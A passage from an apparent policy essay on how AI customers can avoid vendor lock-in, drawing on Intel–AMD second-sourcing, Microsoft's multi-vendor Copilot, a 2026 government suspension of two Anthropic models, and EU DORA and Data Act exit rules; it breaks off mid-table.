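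IBM launched its PC in August 1981 with the 8088, a processor designed by Intel. According to Halfhill's *How Intel Got Big* (2009), IBM told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers because it wanted a reliable supply and lower prices. Chip factories often had production problems, so the military and other important customers also insisted on a second source. Intel was much smaller then than it later became, and IBM also acquired a 20% stake in it. Companies including Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Fujitsu and Harris made Intel's design under licence, and Intel captured only 30% of the 8088 market.

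AMD gave up a competing design to become a second maker of Intel's chips. In its 2005 complaint against Intel, *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corporation*, AMD says this role gave IBM the assurance it needed to launch the PC. But AMD and Intel signed their main agreement in February 1982, after the launch. Werdegar (1994), in the California Supreme Court ruling *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp*, writes that Intel approached AMD because it hoped to make Intel's design the industry standard. So Intel seems to have wanted a second maker for its own reasons too.

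### Why a supplier would help a competitor

Hold-up can also hurt the seller, because customers who expect the price to rise once they have invested may not buy. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, show that a monopolist in this position can earn more by committing to face competition later.

Suppose a computer maker must spend $60 per machine to design its machines around a chip. The chip costs $20 to make and is worth $100 to the computer maker once the design work is finished. A lone supplier could then charge almost $100, so the computer maker would expect to lose about $60 per machine and would choose another chip. If the supplier licenses a second manufacturer for a royalty of $15 per chip, competition brings the price down to about $35, and the computer maker gains $5 per machine. The supplier earns $15 on every chip, whoever makes it, instead of selling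 none.

Farrell and Gallini find that the commitment is worth making only when set-up costs are large. When those costs are small, the supplier can typically earn just as much without it, presumably because a low opening price is enough to attract the customer.

Quality presents a similar problem. In Shepard's *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (1987), buyers care about price and quality, but a contract can fix only the price. A single supplier can't credibly promise good quality, because it could cut quality after the sale. Two licensed suppliers have to compete on quality, so buyers expect better and demand rises. The original supplier can gain from this even if licensing raises the industry's costs. *Technology Licensing to a Rival* gives the example of the VHS video format, which aggressive licensing helped to beat Betamax.

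A second AI supplier might not improve safety, because suppliers compete only on what buyers can see. Two vendors could compete hard on speed and accuracy while both shortened the safety tests that nobody outside could check. Shepard's argument for a second supplier may therefore not extend to safety conduct, even though safety conduct is also hard to specify in a contract.

### How Intel went back to being the only source

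IBM's arrangement lasted for two generations of chips. By the mid-1980s other companies were selling PCs compatible with IBM's, so Intel had more customers and IBM had less power to make demands. Intel had also spent more than $100 million developing its next processor, the 386, and had built enough factories to meet demand alone.

An arbitrator later found that from mid-1984 Intel was determined to be the only source of the 386 and hid this from AMD and the public. Werdegar quotes a 1985 note by an Intel manager saying that the company didn't need a second source, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". Intel feared that its market would shrink if customers found out. This is good evidence for Farrell and Gallini's argument, because it suggests that customers chose chips partly on whether they expected a second maker. It also shows that the expectation alone could be enough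 to make the sale.

AMD had wanted a long-term agreement so that Intel couldn't cut it off from later chips. But under the 1982 contract, AMD had to earn the rights to new Intel products by supplying products of its own that Intel accepted, and Intel stopped accepting them. AMD didn't produce its own version of the 386 until March 1991, more than five years after Intel introduced the chip. After four and a half years of arbitration, the arbitrator ruled that Intel had acted in bad faith, and gave AMD a permanent royalty-free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version. The arbitrator also blamed part of the delay on AMD, which had waited too long before designing its own chip. Halfhill puts Intel's market share at 65% for the 286, the previous chip, and 100% for the 386.

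IBM had a second source while Intel was still easy to replace, but by the time Intel had become hard to replace, the second source's licence did not cover Intel's current product. An AI customer faces a similar problem whenever its vendor releases a new model, because a backup tested against last year's model may not be good enough to replace this year's.

### Compatible chips and incompatible models

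PC software runs only on processors that execute a particular set of instructions. AMD's licensed chips used Intel's design, so computer makers could buy from either company without anyone rewriting the software. AMD kept its chips compatible even after it had to develop them itself. According to court findings reproduced in AMD's *Form 10-Q*, AMD copied the microcode of Intel's 486, the low-level code inside the processor, "bit for bit".

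Intel's licence gave IBM a compatible second chip at once. No two AI vendors' models are interchangeable in this way, so a customer that wants a second supplier has to pay to make its own system work with both, through separate prompts, a portable harness and an evaluation suite.

The nearest equivalent to AMD's chip is the same AI model from another seller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, for example. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that sellers of the same closed model charge almost the same price, which they attribute to contracts with the developer. A second seller can help during an outage, but it won't provide the price competition IBM wanted. Open-weight models come much closer to providing it. In late 2025, at least ten companies sold access to each of 14 such models, often at very different prices. A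 developer that publishes a model gives up the power to raise its price later, an extreme version of the commitment Farrell and Gallini describe.

But a copy has the same faults as the original. If Intel's 8088 design had contained a flaw, AMD's chips would probably have had it too. A customer that objects to how a developer tests its models needs a different model from a different developer, which is the more expensive kind of switch. IBM's example is therefore more useful to a customer worried about price or supply than to one worried about safety.

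### Microsoft adds Anthropic, then its own models

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and built Copilot, the AI assistant in its Office programs, on OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, Copilot's users complained that it was buggy and automated Excel and PowerPoint tasks poorly. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed paying Anthropic for better models. "At the time, that was heresy," he told The Information (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'*). By October 2026, Copilot was dividing its tasks among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

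Microsoft has most recently added its own models, called MAI, to those it uses from other companies. Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-Thinking-1 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. According to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic*, chief executive Satya Nadella announced in July that MAI models were taking over tasks in Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. PowerPoint and Copilot Chat were next.

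Microsoft moved only a small amount of work at first. InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives a figure of tens of thousands of Excel and Outlook prompts a week. That is roughly what one medium-sized customer might send, since the invented retailer in the earlier examples handles about 46,000 chats a week. Headlines such as Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) are accurate, but the change applied only to some apps.

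Microsoft added Anthropic as a second supplier to improve a product that customers disliked. Within about a year it wanted to replace Anthropic, and *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) gives cutting costs as the motive. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called Anthropic very expensive and wanted to reduce and eventually end what Microsoft spent on it.

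It is much harder to show that any of this changed how OpenAI treats Microsoft. Microsoft does get discounts on OpenAI's models, but InternetUA attributes these to a partnership that runs until 2032, not to competition from Anthropic. Microsoft is also OpenAI's biggest backer, so it is hurt too if OpenAI loses business. That makes it a poor example for ordinary customers, who own no part of their vendor and can't build a competing model. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a large software company can move particular tasks between vendors. It doesn't show that a second supplier won Microsoft better terms from OpenAI, and nobody has suggested that safety conduct was the reason for the change.

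Microsoft's choice of suppliers also doesn't automatically extend to its customers. A company that objects to one developer's conduct can avoid that developer's models in Copilot only if Microsoft lets it exclude them.

### How many vendors companies really use

A chart by Messer in Fortune shows the share of enterprises running three or more AI model families rising from 68% to 81%. The numbers apparently come from a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, which Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) describe in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. In the survey, however, the 81% covers models "in testing or production", so it could include a company that uses one model for all its work and is only testing two others.

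Other answers in the survey show how much testing adds. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies. Anthropic's were in production at 44%, or over 63% if tests are included. Between 22% and 44% of the companies must therefore have used both vendors in production. Even 44% is not much more than half of 81%, although companies using other pairs of vendors would raise the total.

The survey covered 100 senior executives at very large companies. a16z acknowledges that the sample wasn't random and may contain too many companies that are advanced in AI. The firm has also invested in OpenAI.

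Records of actual use look different. Demirer and colleagues studied how companies used models through Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The share of companies using only one model in a month fell from over 75% to slightly more than 50%. Most companies that used at least two models in June 2025 still relied on one for over 90% of their use, though a substantial share used a second model for at least 15%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these companies were experimenting.

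The Azure data count models, not vendors, and most of the models were OpenAI's. Companies look more diversified than they are when they use two OpenAI models, such as a large one and a small one. They look less diversified if they use OpenAI through Azure and Claude through Amazon, because the data only include the models on Azure. The data are also older than the a16z survey and cover a wider range of companies, and two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon. Still, both sets of figures could be right, since a large company may well have contracts with three vendors and do nearly all the work in each application with one model. The Pentagon, for example, had four vendors under contract but only one working on its classified networks.

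Demirer and colleagues also used data from the gateway OpenRouter, which show total use of each model but not how most companies divide their work among models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. That fits Kim's finding that most developers stay with their vendor when a model retires.

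Yet Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. These facts are compatible because total use was growing so fast. When xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 quickly took a large share of the traffic, use of the other leading models continued on its earlier trend. A vendor can lose market share without losing customers, so shifting market shares are poor evidence that customers can leave.

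Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that 11% of the companies it surveyed had switched vendor in the past year. That is close to the 8% in Kim's study, although Kim counted migrations and Menlo counted companies. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues at a16z wrote that switching costs were rising. They gave no figure, and cited as evidence that OpenAI's customers often kept older models that "work well enough". Satisfied customers would do the same even if switching were free. I would not rely on either firm's claim alone, because each has a stake in a vendor that benefits if its customers seem loyal.

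### Three ways to buy from two vendors

A company with two AI vendors can use them in different ways, and only some of these make it easier to leave.

The most common arrangement is probably to give each vendor different tasks, which leaves the customer locked in to each vendor for its task. The retailer might use an OpenAI model to answer customers and Claude to write software, because each seems better at its job. If it then wants to leave OpenAI, it already has a signed contract and a completed security review with Anthropic, which the earlier estimate valued at $20,000. But it has no Claude prompts or test results for customer service, and it doesn't know how often Claude would pass a chat to staff.

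Splitting traffic means sending the same kind of work to both vendors. The retailer might randomly assign half its chats to each. To leave one vendor, it would then move that vendor's half to the other, where its prompts already work, and it would have months of results to compare. The retailer should check in advance that the remaining vendor will let it double its use. It also has to maintain two sets of prompts, and shoppers may get different answers to the same question. IBM's arrangement was similar, except that its customers couldn't tell the chips apart.

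A customer with a tested standby gives nearly all its work to one vendor and keeps a second ready. It maintains prompts for both, runs its evaluation suite on the standby whenever either model changes, and tests the standby with a small share of live work or a yearly drill. This costs less than splitting traffic, but problems that appear only at full volume may go unnoticed until the customer switches.

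A customer worried about safety should recheck the second vendor's conduct as often as its model's accuracy. Buying from two AI developers may also help to fund more risky development.

### What a standby is worth

In the earlier example, a customer paid its vendor $6 million a year and faced a switching cost of $3 million. Suppose it can keep a tested standby for $0.25 million a year, which reduces the switching cost to $0.4 million. Over two years, the standby costs $0.5 million and saves $2.6 million if the customer has to leave. As insurance alone, it pays if

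chance of leaving > 0.5 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 19%.

That is about 10% a year. A customer might accept those odds if it thinks its vendor could suspend a model, lose access to a market or fall well behind competitors.

But this calculation assumes that the customer would leave even without a standby. It would have to if the vendor stopped supplying it, but not in a safety dispute. In the same example, escaping the vendor's conduct was worth $1.5 million and the alternative model was $0.3 million worse. Without a standby, the customer would stay and bear the $1.5 million cost of the conduct. With one, it would leave at a cost of $0.7 million, so the standby saves only $0.8 million. A standby kept only for safety disputes is therefore worth paying for only if the chance of a dispute is above 62%.

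| Reason for leaving | Cost without a standby | Cost with a standby | Saving | Chance needed over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor stops supplying the model | $3.3 million | $0.7 million | $2.6 million | 19% |
| Customer objects to safety conduct | $1.5 million (it stays) | $0.7 million | $0.8 million | 62% |

Few customers would put the chance of a serious safety dispute that high, but they could still justify a standby supplier by counting both risks. If the chance of losing supply is 10%, for instance, the chance of a safety dispute need only be 30%. So a company that buys a standby to protect against outages may end up better able to leave over safety than one that tries to justify the expense on safety grounds alone.

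Discounts can change the result. If the vendor takes 5% off for customers that buy only from it, using a second vendor costs another $0.3 million a year. That raises the two-year total to $1.1 million, and the chance of losing supply would have to exceed 42% to justify the expense.

Some discounts are harsher than this. In its 2005 complaint, AMD accused Intel of giving customers who bought enough a rebate on all their purchases, back to the first dollar. Suppose an AI vendor offered our customer 10% off its whole bill if it bought at least 95% of what it needed there. The bill would fall from $6 million to $5.4 million. If the customer then moved a tenth of its work elsewhere, it would lose the discount and pay the full $5.4 million for the rest, so the second vendor would have to work for free to match the original deal.

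New York's attorney general made similar allegations in a 2009 lawsuit, *State of New York v. Intel Corporation*. According to the complaint, the computer maker Dell agreed not to sell any AMD products from 2001 to 2006 in exchange for billions of dollars in rebates and other benefits. Hewlett-Packard allegedly agreed to limit AMD to 5% of its business desktop PCs. A customer negotiating an AI contract should look for discounts that depend on the vendor's share of its work, because they can make even a small live test of a second vendor expensive. The customer is less likely to lose such a discount if it uses the second vendor only for a yearly drill than if it splits traffic evenly.

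The standby may also pay for itself even if the customer never leaves. In Farrell and Klemperer's simple model, a vendor can overcharge an existing customer by as much as the customer's switching cost, so reducing that cost by $2.6 million lowers the maximum overcharge by the same amount. If this helps the customer negotiate 4% off its $12 million bill, it recovers almost all of the standby's cost. This works only if the vendor knows about the standby, so the customer should be willing to show the vendor its test results.

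A price cut doesn't improve safety, so a customer that wants different conduct has to ask for that instead, and the vendor has more reason to agree when all the customer's business is at stake. In the original example, nine customers had to leave together to outweigh the cost of changing the vendor's conduct. If each had already moved half its work to another vendor, it would take seventeen. Splitting traffic does let a customer apply pressure gradually, for example by moving another tenth of its work each month until the vendor publishes a missing test report. A standby customer can make only one large threat, but that threat covers all its spending.

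## The three-week suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A standby supplier is most useful when the main supplier's models become unavailable without warning, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later.

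### The order and how it ended

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic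 couldn't reliably check users' nationality, it also cut off Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

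A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, telling Fox Business that the company's response to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to the think tank CEPA, Anthropic says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and never genuinely asked it to cooperate. Both sides had a reputation to protect, and neither account establishes how dangerous the model was.

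In a letter on 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter also covered those organisations' foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and had offered the government expanded early access to future models for testing. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

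The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, and it sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer that had approved Fable 5 before the suspension therefore got back a slightly different product and had reason to test it again.

### What customers could fall back on

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could return to an older Claude model under the same contract and with the same message format. Most probably still had one in use, since a company that started trying Fable 5 on Tuesday was unlikely to have shut down its previous system by Friday.

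The order stopped every seller of Fable 5, so customers couldn't keep using the model by buying it elsewhere. A gateway that switches between providers of the same model would have had no provider to switch to. Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as well as on its own service, which came first.

A six-month wind-down clause wouldn't have helped either, because Anthropic could not lawfully keep supplying foreign users.

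Even an imperfect fallback would have greatly reduced the suspension's cost to the invented retailer from the earlier examples. Suppose its customer-service agent had depended on Fable 5. The agent normally finishes 160,000 chats a month without help, so over 19 days about 101,000 chats would have gone to staff at $5 each, costing roughly $507,000. If the retailer had instead switched to an older Claude model that passed five more chats in every hundred to staff, the extra cost would have been about $32,000.

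A company could have come through the June suspension without trouble and still have had no leverage from threatening to leave Anthropic. The easiest fallback was another Anthropic model, and any replacement only had to be tolerable for a few weeks, whereas a customer that leaves over safety needs one it can keep using.

Customers without a fallback had to decide whether to wait or start rebuilding for another vendor, not knowing how long the suspension would last. If rebuilding took as long as the model swaps in Marshall's report, over a third of the customers who started on 13 June would not have finished by the time Fable 5 returned. In an emergency, they might have worked faster or skipped the testing.

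### Security teams that used Mythos 5

Security teams had the most to lose. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Even if Anthropic exaggerates, an older Claude model was a worse substitute in security work than in customer support.

Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said many companies with access were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that they had limited time before attackers made full use of similar models. Restoring access after three weeks would not undo an attack through a flaw that a security team would have found in the meantime.

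The best-documented response came two days after the order, when more than a hundred executives and security specialists from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google wrote to the administration asking it to lift the ban. None of the people Bloomberg Government quoted described moving work to another vendor. In Hirschman's terms, the signatories used voice. They directed it at the government because Anthropic wanted the models restored as much as they did.

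The letter is partly inconsistent with the idea that these users had no substitute. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that the signatories argued the ban disarmed Western defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If so, defenders could have used those Chinese models too. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that by the time Fable 5 returned, a Chinese model had matched a top US model on key cybersecurity benchmarks.

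A benchmark score doesn't show how well a model searches a particular company's code, though, and a bank would want to vet an unfamiliar model before showing it unpatched flaws. There were probably other models that could in principle have done the work, but few that a careful security team could have approved in the three weeks before Mythos 5 came back.

Gloster also worried that broad restrictions would push people towards workarounds that their employers couldn't see. Staff who lose an approved tool on a Friday evening may open a personal account with another vendor on Monday. A backup tool that their employer has already approved gives them a better option.

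### Losing a model, a vendor or a jurisdiction

In June, customers lost access to only two models. They would lose the whole vendor if Anthropic went bankrupt or a court shut it down. A government could also restrict every vendor under its jurisdiction. A backup that covers one of these losses may be useless against another.

| What the customer loses | What can replace it | What may fail as well |
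|---|---|---|
| One model | An older model from the same vendor, or another vendor's model | The same model from a cloud company, if the cause is a legal order |
| One vendor | A tested model from another developer | Every other model from that vendor |
| Every vendor in one jurisdiction | A vendor based elsewhere, or an open-weight model the customer already runs | A second vendor in the same country |

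The third loss is plausible because a second US vendor was under pressure in the same month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the model's users, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). So a Mythos 5 user that also had a contract with OpenAI might still have been unable to get OpenAI's best model. Both companies' older models remained on sale, and nobody lost every US model.

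Both companies were dealing with a new system, created on 2 June when the president signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of immediate export controls backed the review. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order against Anthropic and that the law didn't require them to. Because the procedure has so few steps, customers get little warning.

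The threat of export controls has outlasted the suspension. In October, the Pentagon's Emil Michael said they could rein in AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

A second US vendor is less valuable as insurance because the same event could cut off both vendors. In the earlier example, a standby was worth its cost if the chance of losing the main vendor's supply over two years was above 19%. If a third of those losses would also cut off the standby, that threshold rises to 29%.

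Foreign customers are the most exposed, because the order was aimed at foreign nationals and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. A German manufacturer therefore has more reason than an American one to want a backup from outside the United States. Chinese developers were an obvious source, since Z.ai and Moonshot released highly capable open models at almost the same time, according to *Open or Closed*, an event description from the US–China relations group NCUSCR. Buying a hosted service from a Chinese company only replaces one government's control with another's, but running an open-weight model on the customer's own computers avoids most of that problem.

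American companies with foreign staff face a smaller version of the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to know the nationality of the people who use their AI tools. If a vendor could verify nationality, another order of this kind might cut off a company's foreign staff while their American colleagues kept using the model.

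### A departure that customers did not choose

The suspension was an easy test of customers' readiness to leave a vendor. They had used the new models for three days, so they can't have fine-tuned much, rewritten many prompts or learned where the models tended to fail. Losing a model that had run a company's agents for a year would be far harder. The suspension is better evidence of how little warning customers may get. They could lose a vendor's service in an evening even when the vendor had every reason to keep serving them, and only a fallback that already worked would have helped that night.

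Anthropic's response to the order is weak evidence of how a vendor would react to customers leaving over safety. For Anthropic, the order was a little like losing every Fable 5 and Mythos 5 customer at once, and it changed its safeguards within three weeks. But a vendor that loses customers can look for others or offer a discount. Anthropic could do neither, because it couldn't sell the models to foreigners at any price. The change also cost little compared with the sales at stake. In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Anthropic had refused to drop two limits it regarded as matters of principle.

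Customers weren't asking for the change either. The executives wanted the ban lifted, and Anthropic says many users had already complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. If customers had had more influence over Anthropic, some would probably have asked for a classifier that blocked less.

The case also shows why termination rights are hard to draft. A clause letting customers leave whenever a government restricted a model on security grounds would have been easy to use on 12 June, but it would have applied even though Anthropic's conduct may have been sound. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own AI testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

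### Spending after the suspension

Analysts quickly predicted that customers would spread their risk. Futurum Group's *The US Just Switched Off Anthropic’s Frontier Model* saw new support for open-weight models and for AI infrastructure outside the United States. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that excessive controls push buyers towards foreign alternatives, even inferior ones. He cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as precedents. These are forecasts, and foreign competitors may take years to develop.

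Early spending figures show less change. *AI商业模式遭冲击？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays the Financial Times' account of data from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by 70,000 businesses. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's products. Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model released in late July, had overtaken it. Analysts and investors mainly blamed Fable 5's price, and said political uncertainty now mattered less to customers than price and performance. Some of those investors own part of Anthropic and would naturally prefer that explanation.

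The suspension slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so there was no mass departure of customers. OpenAI's annualised revenue also rose, by 35% in the quarter to date, after it released GPT-5.6 at a much lower price than Fable 5. Some of that increase may have come from customers who had become nervous about Anthropic, but the totals don't distinguish them from customers who wanted a cheaper model.

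Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, said a requirement to retain customers' data was another reason for Fable 5's weak sales. He attributed the requirement to the administration, but in its June statement Anthropic described 30-day retention as its own policy, adopted to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The company admitted that the policy carried "real costs for us with customers". If Kharazian is right about the effect on sales, some businesses avoided the model partly because of a safety measure.

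A company that responded by preparing a standby would not show up in any of these figures, since much of the cost would be engineers' time rather than payments to an AI vendor.

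## Laws that require a way out: European banking and cloud rules, US federal procurement

Most companies can choose whether to prepare for losing an AI vendor, but EU law requires banks and other financial firms to plan and test their exit from the technology suppliers they depend on most. Another EU law makes cloud companies help their customers switch, and the US government has told its agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. These rules mainly concern outages, security and competition, so they only partly help a customer that objects to a vendor's safety conduct.

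### Exit plans for European banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other EU financial firms since January 2025. It covers the technology services they buy, which almost certainly include hosted AI models. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online database of laws, every contract for such a service must let the firm terminate if:

- the supplier significantly breaches the law or the contract
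- the firm finds circumstances that could alter how the service performs, including material changes in the supplier's situation
- the supplier has demonstrable weaknesses in managing technology risk, especially in protecting data
- the contract, or circumstances related to it, prevent the financial supervisor from supervising the firm effectively.

DORA probably comes closest of any existing law to combining a right to terminate a contract with the means to use it. If a service supports a "critical or important" function, the firm must also have an exit strategy that identifies alternatives and sets out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or reducing the quality of service to its clients.

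The requirement on quality is demanding if taken literally. The retailer's second model in the earlier estimate passed one more chat in a hundred to staff, and a bank with the same result would struggle to claim that its clients had lost nothing. DORA's requirements are proportionate to a firm's size and the complexity of its services, so a supervisor might accept a small loss, but a bank that has never measured the difference can't show that it is small.

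The contract must also provide an "adequate transition period" during which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves. DORA requires only that the period suit the complexity of the service and sets no fixed length. For a bank that uses agents or a fine-tuned model, the 30 days in Anthropic's standard terms look too short. The bank is in an unusually good position to negotiate on this point, because no EU bank can lawfully sign without such a clause.

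DORA requires exit plans to be "sufficiently tested" but doesn't define a sufficient test. It could be a meeting where managers read through the plan, or a week of running on the second model, as in the switching drill described earlier. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these banks do. Each firm must report to its supervisor at least once a year on its new technology contracts, the types of supplier and the services they provide, but the report doesn't have to include the results of exit tests. Although a supervisor can ask for more, a bank could meet the yearly reporting duty with an untested plan.

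A bank that must have an exit plan can also use it in a safety dispute at little extra cost, whereas a standby kept only for such disputes was hard to justify in the earlier calculation.

When a supplier supports a critical function, the bank and its supervisors must also have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients, the parties can agree on other forms of assurance, and a vendor with thousands of customers will presumably prefer to send them all the same report. An audit of the service a bank buys may also reveal little about how the vendor tests its next model.

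Before signing a contract, a bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already has contracts with that supplier or closely connected suppliers. A bank that buys Claude both from Anthropic and through Amazon has two contracts but still depends on one developer.

DORA also partly addresses the problem that losing one customer may not worry a vendor. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial sector, based partly on how hard it is to replace. One of the authorities then oversees that supplier directly, including by checking whether customers can move their data and applications well enough to use their termination rights. A vendor would find an authority responsible for a whole industry much harder to ignore than a single bank. However, the authority oversees technology risk to financial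 firms, which is narrower than the risks a frontier model may pose to everyone else.

### Switching under the EU Data Act

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and protects customers in every industry. Its chapter on switching covers "data processing services", a broad category that includes ordinary cloud computing. The chapter doesn't mention AI models, so whether it covers a model API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) depends on the Act's definition of that term, which is published on EUR-Lex.

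A model API easily meets most of that definition. Customers reach this digital service over a network whenever they want, and can start or stop using it with little help from the vendor. Many customers share the vendor's computers while the vendor processes each customer's requests separately, as in the Act's description of a "shared pool" of computing resources. Capacity rises and falls with demand, within the vendor's limits.

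The Act probably covers model APIs. A court could disagree, because customers buy a model's answers and never control a server, so they may not count as having access to computing resources. But the Act expressly includes software services, whose customers don't control servers either.

Some AI services could still fall outside parts of the chapter. Services built mostly for one customer are exempt from several duties, but only if the vendor doesn't sell them from its general catalogue. A fine-tune made through a vendor's standard service should therefore remain covered. The chapter excludes non-production versions offered for a limited time for testing, and a vendor might argue that this exclusion covers its preview models.

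A covered customer doesn't need a reason to leave. The contract can require at most two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days. During the transition, the vendor must keep the service running and give reasonable help. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, the vendor can take up to seven months, but it must justify the delay within 14 working days of the request. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. After the transition ends, the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

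The right to an extension resembles the wind-down clause that a customer with agents or fine-tunes would want, but it may not keep a particular model available. The vendor has to continue the service under the contract, and if that contract lets it retire a model with 60 days' notice, the model could be retired before the customer finishes moving.

The Act lets customers leave for any reason, but the vendor can still charge its normal fees until the contract ends, and a fixed-term contract can include a proportionate penalty for leaving early. A right to terminate over safety without a penalty could therefore still determine whether a customer can afford to leave. In the first invented example, a customer with $12 million left to pay would gain $0.8 million by leaving if it owed nothing more. If a quarter of the remaining payments counted as a proportionate penalty, it would owe $3 million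 and lose $2.2 million by leaving.

From 12 January 2027, vendors may not charge for the switching work that the Act requires, including transferring the customer's data out. Until then, they may charge only what the work costs them. Customers will still bear their own migration costs (Nordqvist 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). In October 2026, the European Commission also recommended non-binding contract clauses that distinguish switching charges from ordinary fees and penalties.

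Ending switching charges will save most AI customers very little. The retailer's chats come to about 25 billion tokens a year, or roughly 100 gigabytes of text. At an assumed 10 cents a gigabyte, transferring them would cost about $10, compared with $130,000 for the whole change of vendor. A company moving a large video archive would save much more.

### What a customer could take to another vendor

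The Act requires more of companies that sell basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, than of those that sell software. An infrastructure provider must take all reasonable measures to help a departing customer achieve "functional equivalence". This means that, for features both services offer, the new service produces a materially comparable outcome from the same input, which is almost exactly what an AI customer wants from a second model.

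A software provider has no such duty, but it must offer open interfaces free of charge, with enough information for developers to write software that connects to them. It must also follow common technical standards once the EU has adopted them for its type of service. Until then, it must export the customer's data in a structured, commonly used format. A model vendor therefore has to let customers take their data, but doesn't have to help them get comparable answers from a competitor.

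A customer that rents servers and runs an open-weight model on them would have stronger rights. It could take the model itself to another cloud company, because its licence to use the model doesn't depend on the cloud contract.

A customer can export its inputs and outputs, and the metadata generated by its use of the service. It can also take digital assets, such as applications and settings, if it has a right to use them independently of the contract. The Act excludes anything protected by the vendor's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The table applies these definitions to what an AI customer typically builds. It is an interpretation, since the Act doesn't name most of these items.

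| Item | Can the customer take it? | Use with another vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
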